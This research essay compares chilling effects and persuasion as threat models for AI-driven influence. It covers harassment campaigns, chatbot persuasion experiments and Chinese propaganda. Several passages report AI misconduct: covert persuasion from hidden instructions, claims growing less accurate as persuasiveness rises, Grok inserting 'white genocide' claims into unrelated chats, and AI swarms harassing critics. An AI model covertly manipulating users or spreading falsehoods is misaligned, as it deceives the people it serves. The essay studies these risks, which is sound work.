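# Chilling effects and persuasion as threat models for AI-driven influence

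## What a chilling effect is and how it differs from persuasion

A chilling effect occurs when people decide not to speak or take part in something because they fear the consequences. The term comes from American constitutional law, where judges applied it to vague statutes that deterred people from lawful speech. Scholars have since extended it to government surveillance, lawsuits that companies bring against their critics, and online harassment.

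Chilling effects are relevant to artificial intelligence because language models can help run influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape public debate for a political or commercial client. The models can write posts, answer replies and run fake accounts. People who worry about this usually worry about persuasion, in which a message changes what someone believes, prefers or intends. On a rival view, the main danger to society is that such operations deter people from speaking. Each view is a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what means, to whom and with what result.

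### Two causal chains

In persuasion, an operator publishes a message, a person sees it, the person's belief or preference shifts, and the person then acts differently, such as by voting for another candidate. Any of these steps can fail. Many messages reach nobody, and people who do see one often keep the opinion they had.

A chilling effect starts with an attack on someone for what they have said. The target and the audience (everyone who sees or hears of the attack) come to expect worse consequences for speaking, and some of them say less. Nobody has to change their mind about the issue. A reporter who drops a story on police corruption after a week of threats may be surer than ever that the police are corrupt. But the reporter does have to expect more harm from publishing than before, so a threat needs some credibility. Even a smear that the target knows to be false works if the target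 expects an employer or a mob to act on it.

A chilling effect leads people to self-censor, meaning they withhold something they would otherwise have said. Self-censorship is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe the posts that frightened people did not write.

### From fear of the law to fear of standing out

The law professor Paul Freund first used the term "chilling effect" in a 1951 article, and the US Supreme Court took up the idea over the next 15 years as it struck down anti-communist statutes. Justice William Brennan explained the mechanism in the libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). If critics of officials must guarantee the truth of every factual claim or pay enormous damages, they will hold back even true claims, because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of trying.

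The legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed the first full theory of chilling effects in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He treated chilling as deterrence, as most lawyers still do. As Penney (2022) explains in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, courts make mistakes, so even people who know their conduct is lawful must allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. A rational person weighs that risk, along with the cost of a defence, against the value of speaking. Schauer called the theory a branch of decision theory. Because laws are meant to deter crime, the theory treats deterrence as a harmful chilling effect only when it discourages lawful speech.

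Jonathon Penney, a law professor at York University in Canada, thinks this deterrence account is too narrow and rests on weak evidence. Psychology experiments show that people often do not weigh costs and benefits as the theory requires. Most people also do not know what the law says. Penney cites a review of deterrence research that described the effects as "modest to negligible". Much of that research concerns crime and punishment, though, so it is weaker evidence against the deterrence account of harassment. People who receive many death threats will almost certainly notice them, even if they know nothing about the law. Penney later put the criticism more mildly, telling Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that research has weakened deterrence theory but not fully discredited it.

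Penney's alternative is that chilling is a strong form of conformity. People under threat look for safety in the group and behave as they think others expect them to. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025), lists four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power and authority of whoever makes the threat. The factors add up, so a person who faces several should withdraw further than someone who faces one. A threat tailored to an individual should also have a stronger effect than a general one.

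The book's example of harassment is Stephanie Feldman, a novelist and editor. Someone opened a Twitter account using Feldman's name and photograph, and posted as a feminist who supported "white genocide". Months of daily threats and hate mail followed. Feldman began to self-censor in both books and messages, left social media, and became too frightened to promote a new book online. No law or government was involved. Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, draws the same parallel in *Fear and Free Speech* (2025). According to the abstract on LexBlog, people who fear physical harm from another speaker often speak less and differently, as people who fear official punishment do.

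In Penney's conformity theory, too, chilling produces speech as well as suppressing it. Someone whose group admires abuse, for example, may respond to a threat by joining in the abuse. Penney also holds that people can conform without noticing. This makes the theory broader but less clear, because it is hard to distinguish someone who has unknowingly drifted towards the majority's way of talking from someone the majority has persuaded. The narrower definition of chilling, as a decision made out of fear, separates it from persuasion and is easier to test.

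Courts have been skeptical of both versions. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to let plaintiffs sue over the chilling effects of surveillance, calling these effects "self-inflicted injuries" and too speculative.

### Speech as the weapon

In all the early legal cases, the threat came from the state and took the form of a penalty. *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), by the legal scholar Tim Wu, describes punishment that itself consists of speech. Wu starts from the observation that publishing used to be expensive, so censors targeted publishers. Now anyone can publish, and attention is scarce. Arresting a critic draws attention to them, which a government may especially want to avoid. The government and its supporters can abuse the critic instead, because the changes that made it easier to criticise made it just as much easier to abuse critics.

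Wu traced the systematic use of the method to Russia in the early 2000s, where "troll armies" of paid staff and volunteers swarmed critics by email, telephone and social media while the government hid its role. Wu says the aim is to wear speakers down until they hesitate to write. The idea that abuse silences people predates Wu's essay, which quotes the writer Lindy West. She called the abuse that followed each of her columns a silencing tactic with the message "we'll stop when you're gone", and she eventually quit Twitter. Wu's contribution was to fit such experiences into a general account of how the powerful control speech.

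A year later Carly Nyst, a human rights lawyer, and Nick Monaco, a researcher on political bots, named the practice in *State-Sponsored Trolling* (2018). They defined it as states' use of targeted hate and harassment campaigns "to intimidate and silence individuals critical of the state". After more than eighteen months of research, they presented over fifteen cases from seven countries, beginning with Martha Roldós, an investigative journalist in Ecuador. In January 2014 a state newspaper published her private emails about funding from an American foundation and presented her as effectively a CIA agent. A flood of tweets and memes followed, some alleging that she had a part in her own parents' deaths. President Rafael Correa congratulated the newspaper on television.

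Nyst and Monaco argue that "disinformation" is too weak a word for this. The false story may have persuaded some readers, but it also set off an attack on a critic, which they think was the point. Correa later gave some support to that reading by promising to answer a single hostile tweet with 10,000 "calling you a coward". The report is stronger on attackers' aims and methods than on results, and it does not give a rate at which targets fell silent. Many of the campaigns were over before the research began, and Nyst and Monaco could not always get data on them.

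In *Politicised trolling is worse than fake news*, the columnist Leonid Bershidsky (2018) argued that rational people resist propaganda and irrational people consume only what they already agree with, but that nobody can withstand mass personal attacks. His claim about personal attacks is too strong. Maria Ressa, founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, received an average of ninety hate messages an hour during one attack that Nyst and Monaco describe, and she continued to run the site.

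### Three routes to silence

Silencing is any loss of a person's speech or reach, and a chilling effect is one of several ways to cause it. Nyst and Monaco's cases include three of these ways.

The target may choose to stop, as Feldman did. This is the only route that is a chilling effect and the only one that works through the target's mind.

A platform may remove or restrict the target. Nyst and Monaco describe trolls who flag genuine accounts as fake so that the platform suspends the accounts until their owners prove who they are. Filing many false complaints this way is called mass reporting. The target may be willing to keep talking, and the attacker only has to deceive the platform's moderators or software.

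Other content may also bury what the target says, possibly without the target noticing. When the Bahraini activist Maryam Al-Khawaja spoke at the Oslo Freedom Forum, trolls took over the event's hashtag, so people following it saw the trolls' posts instead of the discussion. Wu calls this technique flooding, or reverse censorship, and cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, most of which change the subject to something cheerful.

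The routes leave different traces. A person who withdraws out of fear posts less, a suspended account stops posting on a particular day, and a speaker whose posts are buried posts as often as before but reaches fewer readers. The routes also need different remedies, since a better appeals process for suspensions doesn't help someone who is afraid to post.

Penney describes another effect of flooding that fits none of these neatly. Drawing on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's work on protest in Turkey, Penney told Hendrix that governments put out so many conflicting falsehoods that ordinary citizens give up working out who is right and disengage. Penney counts this as chilling because uncertainty is one of the four factors. But a citizen who disengages out of confusion is not acting out of fear. If chilling effects are defined by fear, this loss of participation is not one, and it is not persuasion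 either, because the citizen has not been won over to either side.

### A worked example

The deterrence account lends itself to arithmetic. The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no study. Let b be the benefit a person gets from speaking, p the chance that speaking brings an attack, and h the harm an attack would do, with b and h in the same units. The person speaks if

b > p × h.

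Suppose the benefit of speaking is b = 10 and the harm from an attack is h = 200. If the chance of an attack is 2%, the expected harm is 0.02 × 200 = 4, which is less than the benefit, so the person speaks. If the chance rises to 8%, the expected harm is 16 and the person stays silent, even though there is a 92% chance that no attack would have come. The tipping point is b divided by h, which here is 5%. The decision depends on the chance as the person perceives it, so news of an attack on a colleague can have the same effect as being attacked.

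The same inequality shows how an attack can backfire. Suppose the abuse brings the speaker sympathy and new readers, raising b from 10 to 20. The benefit now exceeds the expected cost of 16, so the attack no longer stops them. Wu discusses this as the Streisand effect. It is named after Barbra Streisand, whose lawyer's attempt to suppress photographs of her house led hundreds of thousands of people to download them.

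Now suppose the attackers can make a fixed total of four attacks a month, spread at random over everyone who speaks on a topic. Of the 100 speakers, thirty value speaking at 7 units, thirty at 10 and forty at 25. An attack still does 200 units of harm.

| Speakers left | Chance of attack for each | Expected cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 8 | The 30 with a benefit of 7 leave |
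| 70 | 5.7% | 11.4 | The 30 with a benefit of 10 leave |
| 40 | 10% | 20 | The 40 with a benefit of 25 stay |

The attackers did not increase their abuse after the first month, but each departure concentrated it on fewer people, so the forty speakers who remain face two and a half times the original risk. With two attacks a month instead of four, the expected harm would have started at 4 and nobody would have left. Doubling the abuse therefore drove out sixty of the hundred speakers.

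In practice, attackers do not choose targets at random, and people do not decide whether to speak by calculation. The benefit of speaking may also change as others leave, falling if a person loses allies or rising if no one else is left to speak on the subject. Penney's theory gives a separate reason to expect a cascade, since every departure makes silence look more like the norm.

### What AI makes cheaper

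Harassment on this scale used to take many people. Nyst and Monaco report that the Turkish government kept 6,000 volunteer "social media representatives", and that Rodrigo Duterte's presidential campaign in the Philippines groomed about 500 volunteers. A language model can do much of the writing, including in languages the attacker does not speak. This matters most for small communities, such as exiles or a minority-language press, which an attacker could once reach only through fluent writers.

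AI also makes it easier to research a target. An effective threat mentions details that someone has to find, such as the target's street or child. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that governments can now use AI to read the contents of people's communications and answer questions about their movements, work that used to need human analysts. The essay is about surveillance, but a harasser could use AI the same way on a target's public posts. If Penney is right that tailored threats chill most, AI has made the most effective kind of threat easier to produce.

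Finally, AI makes varying the messages less work. A thousand differently worded messages look like they come from a thousand angry people, whereas identical ones look like they come from a bot, and the target can filter them. Nyst and Monaco observed that campaigns are designed to look spontaneous, partly because this intimidates the target more.

AI helps an attacker less if the attacker lacks power offline. In the Philippines, an online campaign demanded the arrest of Senator Leila de Lima, and the authorities did arrest her. When a government can do this, threats from its supporters are more intimidating than fake accounts alone could make them. In the example, AI mainly raises p, the chance of an attack, and raises h by making the attack more personal, but it does not give the attacker the power to arrest people.

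Wu's argument has only recently been extended to AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that swarms, thousands of AI-run personas that coordinate and adapt to how a target responds, could cheaply harass politicians, journalists and dissidents. Targets may have left public life before monitoring teams can tell the campaign from real criticism. The paper also argues that swarms could persuade people by creating a false appearance of consensus. Penney comes closer to ranking the two dangers. In the conversation with Hendrix, Penney said that disinformation often aims at something other than persuasion, and perhaps something easier, and that AI-generated filler and deepfakes have greatly expanded what governments can do. However, the mechanism Penney describes is confusion, not attacks on individuals. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a risk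 analysis for Africa, describes the use of swarms in coordinated real-world campaigns as still untested and expects mixed teams of humans and AI to come first.

Cheap attacks matter more to silencing than to persuasion because silencing needs far fewer of them to succeed. Suppose a message changes one vote per thousand readers, so an operator who wants 10,000 votes must reach ten million people. But if only five reporters cover a provincial government, an operator who frightens three of them has removed most of the coverage. The province's readers lose that coverage without seeing anything the operator wrote, and its absence may also change what they believe about their government.

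The advantage of chilling speech over persuasion depends on how scarce the speakers are. Wu compares online speakers to moths because their supply is apparently endless. If a commentator on a national controversy is frightened into silence, many others can take their place, but no one can replace a witness to a crime or the only reporter who reads the procurement files.

### Evidence that would tell the models apart

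Persuasion is easier to test than a chilling effect. Researchers can show a message to a random half of a group and compare beliefs afterwards. The persuasion model is more plausible if the message changes beliefs lastingly and affects what people do, and if real operations reach enough people for such shifts to add up. Shifts that are tiny or fade within days count against it.

The best way to test for chilling is to compare people who were attacked with similar people who were not. The chilling model predicts that people who are attacked will speak less afterwards without changing their opinions, that tailored attacks will reduce speech more than generic ones, and that bystanders who hear of an attack will also speak less. The model is wrong if targets carry on as before or gain an audience from the abuse. A drop in posting alone is weak evidence of chilling, because people also stop posting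 when they get bored or are suspended.

Surveys are the most common source of evidence on chilling effects, but a weak one. In a survey that Penney cites, 42% of about 2,200 American Facebook users said they had changed their behaviour on the site after the news in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook data. Such answers record what people believe about themselves, and respondents have to guess what they would have done otherwise. Records of behaviour before and after an event are better evidence. Penney, for example, studied Wikipedia traffic around the time Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013. Experiments are better still, but scarce. Festic, Buchi and colleagues (2026) tested the core chilling hypothesis with an experiment that followed people online over time.

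An influence operation is hardest to classify when it could work through either persuasion or a chilling effect. A crowd of bots that fakes a majority might win people over to the majority's opinion, or might leave their opinions unchanged but make them keep quiet. Dissent disappears from public view in both cases, so a researcher has to ask people in private, where they can answer without repercussions. A change in both private and public answers indicates persuasion, while a change only in public answers indicates a chilling effect.

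## How far AI and online propaganda change minds

Researchers have studied persuasion far more than chilling effects because it is easier to test. Their results depend heavily on the setting. Covert social media posts seem to change very few minds, while a chatbot that argues with a willing listener for ten minutes can shift opinions more than political campaigns usually do.

### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

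Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the posts changed anyone's mind. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and later asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts, covering eight months, from the accounts these people followed, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

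The researchers roughly estimated that 32 million American users could have seen at least one post from the Russian campaign, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained none. The posts also went mostly to people who needed no convincing, since strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did.

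Eady and colleagues then examined how each respondent's views changed between April and the election. People who had more Russian posts in their feeds did not move detectably towards Donald Trump's positions on issues such as the border wall, and they did not come to see the two candidates as further apart. Their votes did not shift either. One of the voting measures also counted people who had preferred Hillary Clinton and then stayed at home or chose a third party, because discouraging such voters may have been a Russian aim. The best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

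The study could have missed a small effect. For all but one of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, it ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The top of the interval for the effect on votes is about the same as Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so a decisive effect is unlikely but not impossible.

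The posts were also not assigned at random, so the people who received many of them may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. The researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read. They did not study Facebook, images or the hacking of political opponents. They also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which fed distrust of elections.

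### Chatbots in survey experiments

Unlike a tweet, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of what difference this makes. The study included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to win them over to one side, and then rated the statement again.

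In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. The points measure how much people agree, so a ten-point shift does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

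Back-and-forth conversation made the models more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift, so politeness towards the researchers can't explain all of the change.

Opinions about candidates should be harder to change than opinions about policies that most people have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned voters (2,306 in the American experiment) to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.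 Three to five rounds of dialogue shifted preferences by more than video adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The political scientist Lisa Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that only people who had initially opposed the chatbot's candidate changed their views, and that the effects were weakest in the United States. Supporters may have stayed put partly because someone who already rates a candidate near the top of the scale can't raise that rating much. The effects may have been weakest in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates.

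Newer results have superseded Argyle's judgment that AI was "likely not superhuman" as a persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the study's finding that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour too, such as signing a petition. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do once they are listening.

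### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbots to see which changes made them more persuasive. They also used a language model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion (points) | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Rose with size among models that the researchers trained alike |
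| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with another prompt |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 | – |

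The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. That difference affected persuasion more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also used a fairly simple method of choosing replies, training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. An operator with a modest budget could do the same without encountering a large AI company's safeguards.

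Most of these changes worked by getting the chatbot to make more factual claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use a sympathetic style of canvassing that political scientists had found promising, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

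Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. Commenting on Lin and colleagues' results, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies even when explicitly told to stay truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

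Tailoring political messages to individuals has only a weak effect, although many people expected AI to persuade by finding the right argument for each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Penney's theory predicts that threats, by contrast, chill more when they are personal. If both are right, AI's ability to research an individual is more useful to a harasser than to a propagandist.

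### Finding an audience

In these experiments, researchers chose a topic and recruited people to discuss it with a chatbot. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who wants to influence an election has to get people's attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because it is unclear how many people would sit through a long political discussion with an AI outside a study.

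Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI and elections are overblown. They review the elections of 2023 and 2024 and conclude that the predicted upheaval did not happen and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more than AI. Their central point is that AI makes content cheaper to produce but leaves attention as scarce as before. The people who consume most misinformation go looking for it, and they could already find plenty online. Readers also judge a claim by its source, and AI does little to make an unknown source trustworthy. A poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a polished one from a stranger.

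Their other main argument is that political messages have little effect even when they reach people. They cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million voters received an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact.

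This evidence is strong for adverts but weaker for chatbots, which can converse with people. Simon and Altay accept that language models can persuade people. They also limit their argument to democracies, and grant that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. Exile communities and readers of a minority-language press may be in that position.

An obvious reply is that chatbots already have an audience. More than a billion people now use AI. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, hundreds of millions talk with chatbots every week, including about politics. *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions use them to look up or create election information. The share of people who got news from generative AI, which Simon and Altay put at 7% in 2025, was already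 rising when they wrote. These users come to chatbots by choice and often trust them enough to ask for advice.

But the companies that run the chatbots control access to that audience. A foreign government with a thousand fake accounts cannot make ChatGPT argue for its candidate, though it can plant material online in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Covert operations also reportedly use AI to converse with members of the public, but they still have to get a stranger to answer. So the reply supports a different threat model, in which the danger comes from whoever controls a popular chatbot. A loose precedent came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

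### A field test in 2026

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could do this quietly and successfully. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like the ones in earlier survey experiments.

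Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden campaign took a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation took them to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. Eady and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as the hidden campaign's, so their null result doesn't rule out that Russian posts worked about as well as Velez and colleagues' chatbot.

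Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

If the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have roughly doubled, to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Part of the remaining gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the hidden one's after days or weeks. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14. Another part comes from the length of the argument, because a chatbot that must not arouse suspicion can only mention its cause in passing. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of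 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for this, since the users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded.

The researchers chose basic income because it touches on jobs and money, which would give the service more chances to raise the argument. When only a third of users had heard about it after five weeks, they added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% still never encountered the argument. Elections would offer fewer chances. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

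The persuasion was also not completely hidden. Users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would persuade more people but also run a greater risk of exposure.

Persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be in an election, because opinions on basic income are unusually weak and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. However, the researchers gave the models restrained instructions and did not train them to persuade, a method that Hackenburg and colleagues found very effective. A separate test showed that subtle instructions can change opinions when users are already discussing the subject. When the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations,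 and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A company setting a risk threshold for persuasion would therefore need to know both how often its chatbot discusses politics and how persuasive it is when it does.

### What weak persuasion implies about silencing

The fact that covert posts persuade few people does not show that they silence many. Eady and colleagues did not measure whether people posted less after seeing Russian propaganda, and the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment did not threaten anyone. An operation that fails to persuade may have no effect at all, since many recent operations have drawn little engagement and posts cannot frighten people who never read them.

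The shortage of attention matters less in an attack on a particular person. Reporters usually look at messages that mention them, so an attacker who wants to frighten one reporter can usually reach that reporter. Frightening the reporter's colleagues is harder because they have to hear of the attack, and the attacker must compete for their attention much as a propagandist does.

Research on persuasion also gives a reason to be careful with the evidence for chilling effects. *Don't Panic (Yet)* points out that studies find much larger effects when they ask people how persuasive a message is than when they measure whether opinions changed. Surveys on chilling effects rely on the same kind of self-report, so they may exaggerate too. Experiments that show volunteers a vivid threat and ask whether they would still post could also mislead, because they guarantee the exposure that a real attacker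 has to achieve, as the paid chatbot conversations did.

Simon and Altay list attacks on journalists and politicians among the threats to democracy that they consider more pressing than AI persuasion. They may be right, but the weakness of persuasion doesn't prove that these attacks are a greater threat. Which threat is greater probably also depends on the operator. A company with a popular chatbot has millions of users and would lose customers if it threatened them, so persuasion is the more plausible danger. A government with a network of fake accounts has few willing listeners and perhaps a few dozen critics it wants to stop. Persuasion is of little use to that government, but harassment is more useful only if it silences the critics.

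## Chinese state propaganda that deters without convincing

A government may benefit from propaganda even if it persuades few people. China's main television news programme, *Xinwen Lianbo*, is so stilted that ordinary people make fun of it, yet the state airs it every evening at seven. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that it discourages dissent by showing how strong the state is, whether or not anyone believes the propaganda. Huang's studies predate generative AI, but they offer some of the most direct evidence that political messages can deter people without convincing them.

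### Propaganda as a show of strength

Huang's theory rests on the idea of a costly signal, an action that reveals something about whoever takes it because others lack the means to take it. The essay *The True Purpose of Propaganda* quotes the main steps from Huang's article. Citizens cannot see directly how strong their government is, but they can see how much propaganda it produces. Putting the same message on every channel takes money and organisation that a weak government lacks. Citizens who see the message everywhere therefore conclude that the government is strong and that a protest would probably fail. Authoritarian states punish people who join failed protests, so most people stay at home. Huang compares the propaganda to election adverts that contain no new information and "burn money" to show a campaign's commitment.

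Dullness can even help, because people may mistake a subtle message for news, but they recognise a crude one as the government's and notice that the government was able to impose it. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) discusses Huang's article of the same name alongside a similar, earlier argument by the historian Paul Veyne about Trajan's Column in Rome. Nobody on the ground can make out the carvings above the first two turns of the spiral, so the column can't have told Romans much about the war it depicts, but its size showed them the emperor's power.

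Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose a strong government would run a nationwide campaign with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and a citizen starts out thinking that their government is equally likely to be either. Once the citizen has seen the campaign, the probability that the government is strong is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

What the campaign claims does not enter the calculation, so it works just as well on someone who thinks every word is a lie.

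The citizen has still changed a belief about the government's strength, which counts as persuasion on a broad definition. But they have not accepted any of the message's claims, and they may like the government less than before. Avoiding a protest is a chilling effect if the person fears arrest, but not if they avoid it because it looks pointless. Huang's theory includes both motives and the studies do not separate them, so it is not certain that the result is a chilling effect.

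### Students and crude propaganda

Huang first tested the theory on students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8.0% said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Huang measured exposure to propaganda by how much course content each student remembered, and controlled for grades, family income and Communist Party membership. *Propaganda as Signaling* reports that students who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

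The survey cannot show that the courses caused these differences. The blog post suggests that more able students may just be better at judging how strong the government is. A reply beneath it, signed "HF" and probably by Huang, points out that the analysis compares students of similar academic standing, whose attention to the lectures varied for more or less random reasons. That answers the objection about ability, but temperament could still explain the differences, since a cautious student might both learn the official line carefully and avoid protests.

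An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the propaganda at random. In Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), 598 people recruited through a Chinese crowdsourcing website in April 2016 saw one of three real pieces of state propaganda or none. The first was a gushing poem about China's leader, Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan declaring state television's absolute loyalty. The second was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The third claimed that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed. Participants then gave their opinions of the country and said whether they would join a "collective walk", well-understood code for a protest.

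| Message | Opinion of country and government (0 to 5) | Interest in moving abroad (0 to 1) | Willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.313 | +0.061 | −0.067 |
| Attack on Ren | −0.203 | +0.068 | −0.084 |
| Praise of the gala | −0.053 (could be chance) | +0.014 (could be chance) | −0.059 |
| All three combined | −0.188 | +0.047 | −0.069 |

The numbers are differences from the group that saw no propaganda. People who saw it thought worse of the government but were less willing to protest against it, which is hard to explain if propaganda works by persuading people. The effect on protest was modest and uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.12 on the one-point scale. Nervousness about the survey does not fully explain the results, because nervous people should have praised the government more. However, admitting a wish to protest is riskier than criticizing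 the government, so some participants may have hidden only their wish to protest.

Huang did not ask these participants how strong they thought the government was, so the experiment supports the signalling theory only indirectly. The effect of the attack on Ren also has a simpler explanation. Ren had lost a popular microblog account after criticising Xi, so readers who knew this saw an example of what happens to critics. They may have reacted to the threat itself, without drawing conclusions from the cost of the propaganda. The editorial had the largest effect on willingness to protest, although the differences between the three messages are well within the margin of error.

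### Later tests

The preprint *Propaganda as Protest Prevention* describes a survey experiment on how Chinese authorities respond to an environmental protest. Negative official labels for the protesters did not change participants' views of the protest but did change their own willingness to protest. This supports Huang's general claim. But the effect depended on how much participants supported the government, and the labels seem to have polarised people, so they may do little to deter committed opponents.

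In *Twisted tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) tested propaganda during a crisis. In December 2022, just after China abandoned its "Zero-COVID" lockdowns, they showed 3,314 people real excerpts from the state news agency Xinhua. Some excerpts were "soft" and cited medical experts, while others were "hard" and issued commands in wooden slogans. Participants then said how likely they would be to protest against a seven-day local lockdown.

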